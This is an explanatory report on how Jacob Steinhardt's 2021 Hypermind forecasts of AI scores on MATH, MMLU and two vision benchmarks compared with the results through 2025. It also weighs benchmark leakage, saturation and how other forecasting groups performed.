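# How Jacob Steinhardt's Hypermind forecasts of AI progress came out in 2024 and 2025, and what people concluded from them

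## The forecasts and how they came out

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for forecasts of AI progress. Forecasters predicted the best AI system's score on each of four standard tests, or benchmarks, on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. AI improved much faster than they expected on two of the tests, one of competition mathematics and one of exam knowledge. In August 2021 the best system solved 6.9% of the mathematics problems. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2025 was 52%, but by then the best systems solved about 95% or more. People still cite the mathematics result in arguments about how predictable AI is.

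### How the contest worked

The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Steinhardt's research group commissioned six questions and discussed the first forecasts in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, an August 2021 post on Steinhardt's blog, Bounded Regret. Four questions were about the benchmarks, and two were geopolitical questions about the computing power behind the largest AI experiments.

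The six questions carried $5,000 each in prizes, or $30,000 in all, split across four dates. The total for each date rose from $3,000 for the 2022 answers to $12,000 for the 2025 answers. Between 60 and 70 people took part.

Forecasters on Hypermind entered a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely they thought each possible score was. Hypermind paid them according to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people earn the most, on average, by reporting what they really believe. The median of the crowd's combined curve is the score that the crowd thought the actual score was equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The 90% credible interval is the range that the crowd was 90% sure would contain the actual score. A forecast whose median is some way off can still be respectable if the actual score falls inside the interval.

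Forecasters could also revise their predictions. Hypermind accepted new predictions for June 2023, for example, until 14 August 2022. So forecasts for the same date were made at different times, and the well-known MATH figures (21% for 2023, 31% for 2024, 52% for 2025) are the oldest, from the summer of 2021. They measure how well people could forecast up to four years ahead, but don't show what the same people thought a year before each deadline.

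### The four benchmarks

MATH is a collection of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, each with one short final answer that a computer can check. In one of the harder problems, the infinite sum 1 + cos²θ + cos⁴θ + … equals 5, and the solver has to find cos 2θ. The sum is a geometric series, so it equals 1/(1 − cos²θ), or 1/sin²θ. So sin²θ = 1/5, and cos 2θ = 1 − 2 sin²θ = 3/5. A system is scored only on its final answer, so it gets full credit for reaching 3/5 by a bad method and none for a good method with a slip at the end.

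When Steinhardt's group created the MATH benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what any model could do. That view was understandable in 2021. Steinhardt expected most people to score below 50%, and an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist got about 90% under time pressure.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The best system in mid-2021 scored about 50%.

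The remaining two benchmarks test vision. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. The contest used an adversarial version, in which an attacker makes small changes to each image that would not fool a person but are chosen to make the system misclassify it. The score is the share of images the system still classifies correctly. Something Something v2 is a set of short videos of people doing simple things with objects, such as pushing something from left to right, and the system has to name the action.

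### What counted as a score

Benchmark scores depend heavily on what developers may do to get them, so the contest had rules about which scores counted. Metaculus, a public site that combines many people's forecasts into one community prediction, later ran copies of the questions, and its *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* reproduces Hypermind's terms for MMLU. ("SOTA" means state of the art, the best score to date.) The answer was the highest score that any eligible model had achieved by 30 June. Unreleased models were eligible if their developers had reported the score in a paper or through an official channel, such as a company blog. Models trained specifically on MMLU data were not. Doubtful cases would be settled by checking a public leaderboard.

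For MATH, the best guide to how the training rule worked in practice is a ruling Steinhardt made in 2023. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had tuned a version of GPT-4 on worked solutions to MATH's training problems, had it attempt each problem in the separate test set many times, and took the most common answer. This method scored 69.6%, and Steinhardt accepted the result. The team scored roughly ten points higher by having a second model pick the most promising solution, but Steinhardt rejected that score because the team had used data that the rules excluded. The rule therefore allowed systems to train on MATH's training problems and to make many attempts at each question.

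People disputed whether MATH scores should count when a model could use a calculator or run code. In August 2023, some weeks after that year's deadline, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH from a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Dan H, who commented on Steinhardt's review as one of the benchmark's makers, argued that such scores should not count. The competitions behind MATH ban calculators, and so did the tests that produced the human scores. A solver with a computer can also try a thousand candidate answers and keep the one that works, which takes no mathematical insight. Dan H did not object to calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams behind it allow them.

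Other commenters disagreed. One found nothing in the text of the Metaculus question that ruled out code. Another pointed out that a neural network could in principle contain something like a calculator, which makes the line between a model and its tools look arbitrary. The objection about tools seems right for a test of problem-solving, but it probably didn't affect the outcome. The 84.3% score came too late for the 2023 round, and by the 2024 deadline a model without any tools had scored higher.

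### The 2022 and 2023 rounds

The table compares the crowd's median forecasts with the results. The results for the first two rounds are official because they come from Steinhardt's published reviews. The MATH results for the last two rounds are a reconstruction.

| Benchmark | 30 June | Median forecast | Best score | Gap in points | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | Official |
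| MATH | 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | +48.6 | Official |
| MATH | 2024 | 31% | 91.1% | +60.1 | Reconstruction |
| MATH | 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | at least +42.8 | Reconstruction |
| MMLU | 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | Official |
| MMLU | 2023 | 72.5% (as of July 2022) | 86.4% | +13.9 | Official |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Official |
| Something Something v2 | 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Official |

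In 2022 both language benchmarks landed outside the crowd's 90% credible intervals. The MATH result of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published it on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline, which Steinhardt heard was a coincidence. If Google had published it a day later, the question would have resolved at around 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

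It would be a mistake to rely on the 2022 figure alone, because it depended on the luck of the date, though no other round was affected. Minerva's score was already within two points of the crowd's forecast for 2025, and a year later the official MATH score was well above that forecast.

The 2023 round reflects worse on the forecasters in one respect, because they had just seen how the first one went. In July 2022, their median forecast for MMLU a year later was 72.5%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4% with only five example questions in its prompt, which was again far outside the predicted range. They did better on MATH, where the range they revised after Minerva included the actual result. The 48.6-point gap in the table is for the 2021 forecast.

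### The 2024 and 2025 rounds

Neither Hypermind nor Steinhardt appears to have published a resolution of the last two rounds, and the Metaculus copies of the questions don't supply the missing results. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) closed to predictions on 29 June 2025 and was afterwards listed as waiting for a resolution. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* does show the 69.6% result for 2023, but the figures beneath it, 91.1% and 96.8%, are medians of the community's forecasts, apparently for 2024 and 2025, rather than results. This report therefore reconstructs the scores for those years from what developers had reported by each deadline.

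The leading candidate on MATH for June 2024 is a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 specialised for mathematics. In May 2024 Google reported that it scored 91.1% without code or other tools. The model generated 256 solutions to each problem, and a selection step chose among them. With one solution per problem, it scored 80.6%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model released ten days before the deadline, scored 71.1% with one attempt per problem.

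It is unclear whether the 91.1% would have counted. The number of attempts would not have ruled it out, since Minerva's 50.3% and the 69.6% of 2023 both came from voting over many attempts. The selection step is more doubtful. Steinhardt had thrown out a similar result in 2023 because of the data behind it, and Google did not publish enough about its training data for an outsider to apply the same test. If the 91.1% is excluded, the natural replacement is the 80.6%, which is still about 50 points above the crowd's forecast of 31%.

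On MMLU, the best scores in June 2024 were around 90%. Google had reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, using 32 sampled answers per question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 88.7% with the simpler method that OpenAI had used for GPT-4. A separate 2022 forecasting tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), also had questions about MATH and MMLU in 2024, which its organisers resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that models scored significantly higher on both benchmarks than participants had anticipated. This independently supports the direction of the 2024 result, but not any exact figure.

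The best score on the MATH dataset by June 2025 was at least 94.8%, provided that OpenAI's model o1 would have met Hypermind's rules. OpenAI reported that score for o1 in September 2024. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had asked Metaculus users a similar question with a closing date of 1 January 2025, and it resolved at 94.8%.

The actual record was probably a few points higher. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported 97.3% for its model R1 in January 2025, and by the spring OpenAI listed its o3 and o4-mini models at about 98%. Both companies used MATH-500, a sample of 500 test problems, so these scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. By 2025 leading developers also disclosed very little about their training data, so nobody outside could rigorously check the rule against training on the benchmark. Still, several companies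 had models in the high nineties, so disqualifying any one of them would have changed the answer by only a point or two.

MMLU scores had less room left to rise. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a paper that introduced a much harder replacement test, reported that the leading models scored over 90% on MMLU in January 2025. An OpenAI model had the highest score of any publicly available model at the start of that year, according to the resolution of Metaculus' *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab* (2024). A few months later, OpenAI reported a score of about 93% for o3. The MMLU record rose by about 19 points between June 2022 and June 2023, but by only about seven over the next two years.

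### The vision benchmarks

Adversarial CIFAR-10, a vision benchmark, was the only one of the four on which the crowd was too optimistic in 2022. It forecast 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%. Researchers passed 70.4% in early 2023, more than half a year later than forecast. By June 2025, the top entry on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for this kind of test, was at about 75%.

The crowd was slightly too pessimistic about Something Something v2 in 2022. Progress then nearly stopped, with the best models scoring 75.3% in June 2022 and between 77% and 78% three years later. Steinhardt's 2023 review covered only MATH and MMLU, so neither vision benchmark has an official result after the first round.

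Over the same three years, the MATH record rose by at least 44 points and the MMLU record by about 25, compared with roughly nine points on adversarial CIFAR-10 and two on the video test. AI beat the forecasts on only two of the four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU.

### How large the MATH miss was

The miss on MATH peaked at about 60 percentage points in 2024, then shrank to between 43 and 46 in 2025. Because a score cannot exceed 100%, the 2025 median forecast of 52% could have been at most 48 points too low. The smaller miss therefore doesn't show that the 2021 forecast was catching up with actual progress.

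Error rates avoid this problem. In 2022 the crowd expected the best system to get 87.3% of the problems wrong, and it got 49.7% wrong, so the forecast overstated the errors by a factor of about 1.8. The factor was 2.6 in 2023 and nearly 8 in 2024 (or 3.6, with the more cautious score of 80.6%). For 2025 the crowd expected 48% wrong. A score of 94.8% means 5.2% wrong and a factor of about 9, while a score of 98% would make the factor 24. That last figure is less reliable, since a one-point difference in the score changes the factor a lot near the ceiling. But by this measure the forecast was further off each year.

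The result also fell outside the crowd's uncertainty range for 2025, which ran from roughly 40% to 60%. That range may have been too narrow partly because Hypermind's interface limited how wide a curve people could enter. Even so, the result was at least 94.8%, almost 35 points above the top of the range.

The crowd's 2025 forecast had already failed before the arrival of reasoning models, which are usually suggested as the cause of the miss that nobody could have foreseen in 2021. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024, after three of the four deadlines had passed. By then, older kinds of model had reached 91%, or 81% on the cautious reading, which was 39 or 29 points above the 2025 forecast. Reasoning models can account only for the later rise to the high nineties.

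## What near-perfect scores on MATH and MMLU show

By June 2025 the best systems scored about 95% or more on MATH and about 93% on MMLU. These scores could mean that AI got much better at mathematics and exam questions, and that the forecasters failed to predict it. The scores could also overstate what the systems can do, because test questions leaked into training data, developers trained for the test, and companies published whichever result looked best. In that case, the forecasters might have been roughly correct about ability and wrong only about scores. There is good evidence of inflated scores, but the inflation looks too small to explain the forecasters' error on MATH.

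### How high a score can go

Even a perfect system would not score 100% on MMLU, because some of the questions are faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions checked.

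A perfect system's expected score on a faulty question depends on the type of fault. If the answer key is wrong, the system loses the point by answering correctly. If two options are correct and the key lists only one, it has an even chance of getting the point. If no option is correct, it can only guess among the four. If the question is unclear, its chance is somewhere between that of a guess and certainty.

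| Type of question | Share of MMLU | Points a perfect system could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 93.51% | 93.5 |
| Unclear question or options | 2.91% | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| Several correct answers | 1.54% | about 0.8 |
| No correct answer | 0.62% | about 0.2 |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% | 0 |
| All questions | 100% | about 95 to 97 |

OpenAI's published score table, *simple evals*, lists 93.3% on MMLU for o3 at its highest reasoning setting. That is two to four points below the estimated score of a perfect system. This ceiling is a rough estimate because nearly a third of the estimated errors in the test come from professional law, where experts checked 100 of 1,534 questions.

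Gains in percentage points also understate how much a system improves near the top. A system that goes from 90% to 97% cuts its errors from 10 per 100 questions to 3, a 70% reduction. Going from 50% to 57% is also a gain of seven points, but it cuts errors by only 14%.

For the same reason, systems with similar MATH scores can differ greatly in ability. *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder set of American competition problems because MATH was close to saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the top systems. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 90.0% on MATH and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.5%, but on the 197 hardest HARP problems, o1-mini averaged 41.1% and Gemini 9.6%.

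We can therefore learn little from a forecast near the top of a bounded scale. When Barnett's Metaculus question about MATH closed at the start of 2025, the community's prediction was 95% and the answer was 94.8%. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because OpenAI had announced the 94.8% months earlier and no new model could have raised the answer by more than 5.2 points. Someone who expected slow progress from there and someone who expected AI to surpass every living mathematician would both have had to answer between 94.8% and 100%.

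At that level, the choice of tester can affect a score more than the choice of model. Two independent testers got different results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, the sample behind many of the later scores. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* gives it 99.4%, or three wrong answers, while Vals AI's *MATH 500* gives it 96.0%, or 20 wrong answers. That 3.4-point gap is much larger than the 0.4 points separating the top three models on the Vals AI list. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

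### Whether MATH-500 can stand for the full test

MATH-500 consists of 500 problems picked uniformly at random from MATH's 5,000 test problems, and its mix of subjects and difficulty levels resembles that of the full test. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*) created the sample at OpenAI during the work that produced the official 2023 result. They wanted more problems to train on, so they moved the other 4,500 into their training set. Some commenters on AI forums have mistakenly called MATH-500 the hardest part of MATH, which would make the 2025 scores more impressive.

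The research group Epoch AI has tested models separately on *MATH Level 5*, the 1,324 MATH test problems with the highest difficulty rating. It chose these problems because models were not yet scoring near the maximum on them.

A random sample of 500 problems is large enough to stand for the full test here. A system that would get 97% on all 5,000 problems will usually score within about 1.5 points of that on the sample, and an error of a point or two would make no difference to a comparison with a forecast of 52%. Steinhardt also accepted a score on these 500 problems in 2023, when the result was 69.6%. OpenAI says in its notes to *simple evals* that it has used MATH-500 for every model from o1 onwards, so its 94.8% for o1 may come from the sample too.

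However, random sampling does not prevent leakage. The problems and their solutions are public, and a developer who copies OpenAI's split trains on nine-tenths of the original test problems.

### The case that scores are inflated

The most direct evidence of leakage comes from showing a model part of a question and asking it to continue. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the problems without seeing the whole question. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, reproduced the rest in 3.8% of cases and correctly answered 2.4%. Qwen did not reproduce the rest of any problem in a newly released set.

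*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which answered 60% of shortened MATH-500 problems but 3.3% of shortened problems from a 2025 competition. Some of that drop could be because the competition problems were harder, but difficulty can't explain how a model reproduces the exact wording of a question it has supposedly never seen.

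None of the record scores used to settle the contest came from Qwen models, and outsiders cannot check the training data of the systems that did set them. Lightman and colleagues thought some MATH test problems were probably in their model's training data, although they had tried to filter them out and saw no clear signs of memorisation in its solutions. They also tested the model on exams published after they had collected the data. Scored on the most common of its 100 answers to each problem, it got 61.3% across all the new exams, but 32.8% on the 84 problems from the AMC 10 and 12, two of the competitions that MATH draws on. The AMC score is less than half the model's MATH score, although MATH may contain a larger share of easy problems.

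Training can also fit a model to a test without any leak. Developers automatically reward models when the final answer matches the key, and competition problems with short answers suit this method unusually well. To check whether models relied too much on familiar solutions, *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered 279 of the hardest MATH problems so that the original steps no longer worked, and scores dropped significantly.

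The scores also reflect selective reporting, because the contest counted only the highest eligible score and so favoured whichever developer used the most generous method. For example, Google reported 90.0% on MMLU for Gemini Ultra, while *simple evals* lists the same model at 83.7%. About ten points of the MATH record set by Google's specialised Gemini 1.5 came from repeated attempts.

MMLU's faulty questions can be used to check for memorisation, because a model that had memorised the answer key would do about as well on them as on sound questions. Gema and colleagues found that some models did so in professional law and formal logic. In virology, though, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all questions and 91% on the sound ones, so it had clearly not memorised the whole key. The evidence on MMLU is therefore mixed. Score inflation of 10 to 14 points would have been enough to account for the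 forecasts' misses in 2022 and 2023.

### Scores on new competitions

The best way to avoid leaks is to use questions that did not exist when developers trained the model. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, does this by running models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 30 models on 149 problems from five 2025 competitions. For the four competitions that ask only for a final answer, each model tried every problem four times and received its average score.

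They also looked for leakage by comparing scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American competition whose older problems are widely available online. They used human results to adjust for any difference in difficulty between the two years. Most models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 edition than expected from their 2025 scores, and one did nearly 60 points better. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition.

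But the top models also did very well on the new problems. OpenAI's o3 averaged 87.6% across the four final-answer competitions, with o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro just behind. On the 2025 HMMT, o3 scored 77.5%, against 66.8% for the top 1% of human contestants. The researchers found problems similar to eight of the AIME questions online, but these were mostly easy and made little difference.

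This is strong evidence that the 2025 MATH scores mostly reflected real ability. MATH includes AIME problems alongside many easier ones, so a system that solves 87% of new AIME-level problems should solve nearly all of MATH without having seen it.

The evidence for 2024 is weaker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71.1% on MATH in June 2024, but it solved only 2.5% of the new AIME and HMMT problems in MathArena's tests. One person who had bet against rapid AI progress concluded from the early MATH results that the benchmark was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. That seems at least partly right for the models of 2022 to 2024.

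Still, the scores would have beaten the forecasts even if leakage had inflated them substantially. Suppose every record MATH score was 20 points too high, the top of the range that MathArena found for most models on the 2024 AIME. The corrected scores would be about 30% for 2022, 50% for 2023, 61% for 2024 (using the cautious figure) and 75% for 2025. The crowd's 2021 forecasts for those years were 13%, 21%, 31% and 52%. The 2025 forecast would have been right only if leakage and other inflation had added at least 43 points.

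### Olympiads and open problems

A model can still get credit in a final-answer competition for a right answer reached by bad reasoning, but not in a proof competition, where the reasoning is graded. In early 2025, the models that scored around 87% on final answers got under 25% on the proofs of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, according to Balunović and colleagues.

The gap narrowed quickly. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Olympiad officials graded Google's proofs. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs.

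Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little new ability. The five solved problems were rated 25 or below on a difficulty scale devised by the coach of the US team, and the unsolved one was rated 50. A year earlier, another Google system had solved a problem rated 40. Epoch AI was impressed by the models' reliability, though, since they had one submission per problem and left no logical gaps.

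That objection does not apply to the 2026 Olympiad. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, were the first to announce perfect scores. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that several systems had scored 42 out of 42. She added that by August, AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open research questions with proofs or counterexamples verified by formal proof checkers.

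Open problems are the cleanest test, because nobody has an answer that could leak. After the 2025 medals, the mathematician Daniel Litt cautioned that Olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while high-quality research takes months or years (quoted in Willison 2025). He listed long-term planning and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles for AI. About a year later, AI agents had nonetheless settled the questions that Cotra counted.

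These results make it very hard to argue that AI's apparent progress in mathematics came only from leaked tests. But they come from later systems, often with far more computing time per problem, so they can't show that any particular MATH score from 2022 or 2024 was unaffected by leaks. They also provide almost no evidence about MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge of other subjects.

Few people have cited the Hypermind contest when discussing saturation. Papers on the subject generally rely on the scores alone. One exception is Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher and former doctoral student of Steinhardt's. In OpenAI's Olympiad announcement, he recalled forecasting in 2021 that AI would reach 30% on MATH by July 2025. At the time, he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

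### What replaced the two benchmarks

Developers moved to harder question sets for general knowledge, such as Humanity's Last Exam. For mathematics, they first turned to recent competitions, which stayed hard enough to be useful tests for about a year. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a follow-up from the MathArena team, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 97% on both the AIME and HMMT by that May. The best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on that contest, while GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 problems.

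MathArena now relies more on questions drawn from new research papers. GPT-5.5 solved 74% of those with a short final answer. When the team altered statements from papers to make them false and asked for a proof, it avoided claiming to have one 72% of the time, and every other model did far worse. GPT-5.5 solved only 17% of problems when it had to write proofs that Lean, a proof-checking program, would accept. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level problems, and has started to track how mathematicians use AI. Its *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April.

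Forecasting questions have only partly shifted to harder tests. Metaculus added one on the best score on Humanity's Last Exam before 2026, with a median forecast of 51.9%, so the actual score could fall well above or below the forecast. But it also lists a question about a reading test for 2030, and the median forecast there is already about 97%. Annual surveys, including the one reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, have begun to ask about AI progress more broadly.

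Some forecasters have stopped using percentage scores. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. This measure isn't capped at 100%. By early March, her forecast already looked too low.

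## Whether the miss shows that forecasters underestimate AI

The 2021 forecasts for MATH were far too low, even after a generous allowance for inflated scores. People disagree about how far this generalises. Some treat it as one example of a broad tendency to underestimate AI. Others think the contest was a weak test, because Hypermind paid forecasters little and restricted the predictions they could enter. Others accept that the forecasters were wrong, but think the mistake was easy to correct or came from a surge in AI spending that nobody foresaw. Several other groups have since forecast AI progress, and their results settle parts of this dispute.

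### The case for a general bias

In a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra concluded that recent progress in language models had surprised experts. Her leading evidence was the Hypermind contest, in which forecasters "massively undershot reality" on both MATH and MMLU. She also cited surveys of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected game-playing and robotics to advance faster than they did, and language abilities to advance more slowly. In mid-2022, researchers still thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, which ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do within months.

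Cotra's claim was about language models, and she thought researchers' benchmark forecasts had improved by late 2022. But she expected spending on training to be another surprise. Participants in the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025. One commenter found that the XPT's experts had started with much higher estimates, then lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with strong track records. Another suspected that superforecasters defer to each other too much.

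Forum posts continued the argument into 2025. One compared the 52% forecast for MATH with a score of 97.3%, and argued that people who forecast AI by analogy with past cases will go badly wrong because runaway AI progress has no precedent. This is a poor explanation of the MATH miss, even if it may be true of runaway progress, because benchmarks have plenty of precedents, as a reply pointed out. A commenter on Steinhardt's 2022 review had already given the example of LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter, who admitted to judging with hindsight, thought this precedent should have led forecasters to give a MATH score of 80% more than a 5% chance.

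### Low pay and a restrictive interface

Hypermind's prizes averaged about $80 per participant for each benchmark, or $20 for each of the four dates, which gave forecasters little reason to spend a day on research. Sempere writes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that forecasting platforms generally pay little or nothing, so forecasting remains a hobby and people spend a fairly short time on questions that may need deep study.

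Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own predictions for the contest, had complained about the limit in his notes on MMLU. He later estimated a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% interval would have included the 2022 MMLU result, and thought the same might be true of the crowd. He hadn't reached the limit on MATH, where he called his prediction quite poor. With a more flexible tool he would probably have put more weight on high scores, but he was 90% sure that the actual 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

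Steinhardt also answered these complaints by pointing to a second forecast. He had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, around $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using a different tool that put no limits on the shape of the forecast. They gave about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022.

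Samotsvety's forecast is strong evidence against blaming the MATH miss on Hypermind. Its median for 2026 must have been below 50.3%, while the Hypermind crowd expected 52% for 2025. So a well-paid, well-regarded team with a better tool was, if anything, more cautious.

The complaints are stronger for the second round. A participant who commented on Steinhardt's review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), thought Hypermind's traders were less informed than others. They recalled that the site displayed current scores, which may have pulled uninformed guesses down. They also asked whether the 2023 results included old forecasts that nobody had updated. Nobody answered, but outdated forecasts can't fully explain the miss, because the crowd had raised its median forecast for MATH in 2023 from 21% to 64.1% by July 2022. Nor do they explain the 52% forecast, which was new in 2021.

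### Whether forecasters could correct the error

The best evidence that forecasters could predict AI progress comes from Metaculus. In July 2022, shortly after Minerva, its median forecasts for the best MATH score were 83% for 2024 and 88% for 2025. The actual best scores were 91.1% (or 80.6% on the cautious reading) and at least 94.8%. For MMLU, the medians were 88% and 93%, and the best scores were about 90% and 93%. These forecasts were made two and three years ahead, and the largest miss was about eight points.

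It would be unfair to compare these numbers directly with Hypermind's 52%, because the Metaculus forecasters had seen Minerva. The forecasts that both crowds made for June 2023 are a better comparison, since both date from July 2022:

| Benchmark | Metaculus median | Hypermind median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 74% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | about 83% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

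Hypermind and Metaculus forecasters did about equally well on MATH, but Metaculus forecasters were much closer on MMLU. Higher pay or a bigger crowd probably doesn't explain the difference, because Metaculus forecasters mostly compete for points rather than money, and only 60 people forecast on Metaculus' MATH question over its three years.

Steinhardt's 2023 review ranked Metaculus first, about level with Steinhardt himself, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The ranking of the two XPT groups was provisional, because the XPT had asked about 2024 and 2030 and there were no results to score it against yet. Steinhardt instead compared the groups' forecasts with Metaculus' newer ones for 2024, which gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. Metaculus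 was therefore used to judge forecasters it was being ranked against, though the XPT's own results later supported the order.

Steinhardt's ranking also reversed his view from a year earlier, when he thought experts were worse than professional forecasters. He attributed much of the change to effort. In 2022 he had been thinking of experts' hallway remarks, whereas the experts he scored in 2023 had written down probabilities and had a small financial incentive to be accurate.

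Another explanation is that forecasters in 2021 understood the technology but expected less investment in AI than it received. The commenter who suggested this, as a charitable reading of the sceptics' case, added that progress per dollar may even have been slower than forecasters expected. Nobody in the discussion had figures to test either claim.

Spending can't explain much of the first miss. Minerva's largest version was nearly nine times the size of the one below it, but scored only seven points higher on MATH. The smaller version, at about 43%, would still have beaten the forecast of 12.7% by 30 points. Larger budgets probably mattered more in later years. But forecasting a score includes forecasting how hard companies will try to raise it, so failing to foresee the spending would still be a forecasting mistake.

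### The XPT results

The XPT gives the clearest comparison between experts and superforecasters. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored their answers to the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Its September 2025 summary gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
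|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The probability of any exact score is close to zero, so the first three rows must refer to ranges, presumably scores at least as high as the actual one. On that reading, the superforecasters gave AI about a 1 in 11 chance of doing so well on MATH. A good forecaster should expect a 1 in 11 event now and then, so no single row proves much.

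According to Steinhardt, the benchmark questions were about 2024, so we shouldn't compare those forecasts with the MATH scores of 97% or 98% from 2025. He didn't say which day in 2024, which matters because OpenAI's o1 raised the MATH record to 94.8% that September. The year is easy to confuse with 2025 because the cut-off for resolving questions is mid-2025 and the Olympiad gold came in July 2025.

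The superforecasters' first forecast on the MATH question was much worse than their final one. In that first forecast, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, about when Google reported that its Minerva model had scored 50.3%. Steinhardt suspected that some superforecasters had run out of time, and that experts may have looked better only because they had already heard about Minerva.

These results fit Cotra's view better than the idea that Hypermind was uniquely bad. But they don't show that forecasters underestimate new technology in general. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that both superforecasters and experts were far too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic about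 both AI and carbon capture, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Doing the same would not have helped the 2021 forecasters on MATH, because the trend there was nearly flat. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark, found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and suggested that substantial progress would need better methods.

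### Forecasts for 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest produced much better forecasts. AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly its newsletter readers and social media followers, to predict AI progress during 2025, and Epoch AI compared their predictions with the results. Some respondents also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the result, and the last column shows how often it did.

| Benchmark | Task | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
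|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
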